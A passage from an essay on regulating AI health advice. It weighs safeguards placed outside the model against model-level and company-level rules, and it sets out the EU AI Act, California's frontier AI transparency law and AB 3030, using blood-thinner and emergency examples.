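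They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly lie outside the model, for example in email filters. For health advice, the equivalents would be a pharmacist who asks about a missed refill or an app that collects the patient's history before it answers. Google's study of appointment preparation offers some support for this view because the improvement came from the instructions, not the model (see section 7).

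However, the essay is mostly about people who want to do harm and so have a reason to hide the context. A patient usually wants the assistant to know what matters. A model that reliably asks about heart valves before it discusses blood thinners can get some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say it lacks, in every product. Some weaknesses, such as missing the asthma emergency, also seem to come from the model itself (see section 7).

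The main argument for regulating models is that some dangers don't depend on a particular product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that these abilities can spread quickly, especially if others copy or steal the model. It therefore proposes that developers of the most capable models assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the models and keep monitoring them afterwards. The argument is strong for regulating a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because regulators who waited for a product with that stated purpose would act too late.

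For everyday advice, the case for rules on models is more practical. The developer can correct a model's error about the blood thinner apixaban once, for every app that uses the model, while an app's maker can often only work around it. There are also far fewer developers than apps, so a regulator can watch them more closely. But nobody can test a model for every use before release. The amount of computing power used in training, a common trigger for such rules, is also a poor guide to whether an answer on blood thinners is safe, because a small model can get a dose wrong as easily as a large one.

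In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than individual models. Features such as research spending would determine which companies the rules cover. A regulator could then examine how a company tests its models, handles incidents and uses AI internally, without starting again at each release. This suits risks that come from the company's own decisions, but it would do less about a start-up that builds a carelessly designed medication app on someone else's model.

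Current laws combine these approaches. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them and give companies that build on them information about what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The rules for high-risk uses apply separately to the finished system. If a company builds a medical device on a general model, it should get information from the model's provider but still has to show that the device is safe.

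California also has laws at both levels. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as certain kinds of incident that could each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Wrong advice that harms thousands of patients one at a time would not normally qualify.

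An earlier California law, AB 3030, applies to clinics and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about their care. The message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A patient whose clinic sends her an unreviewed AI message about stopping apixaban has a right to that notice. If she asks ChatGPT instead, AB 3030 doesn't apply, because no clinic sent her the answer.
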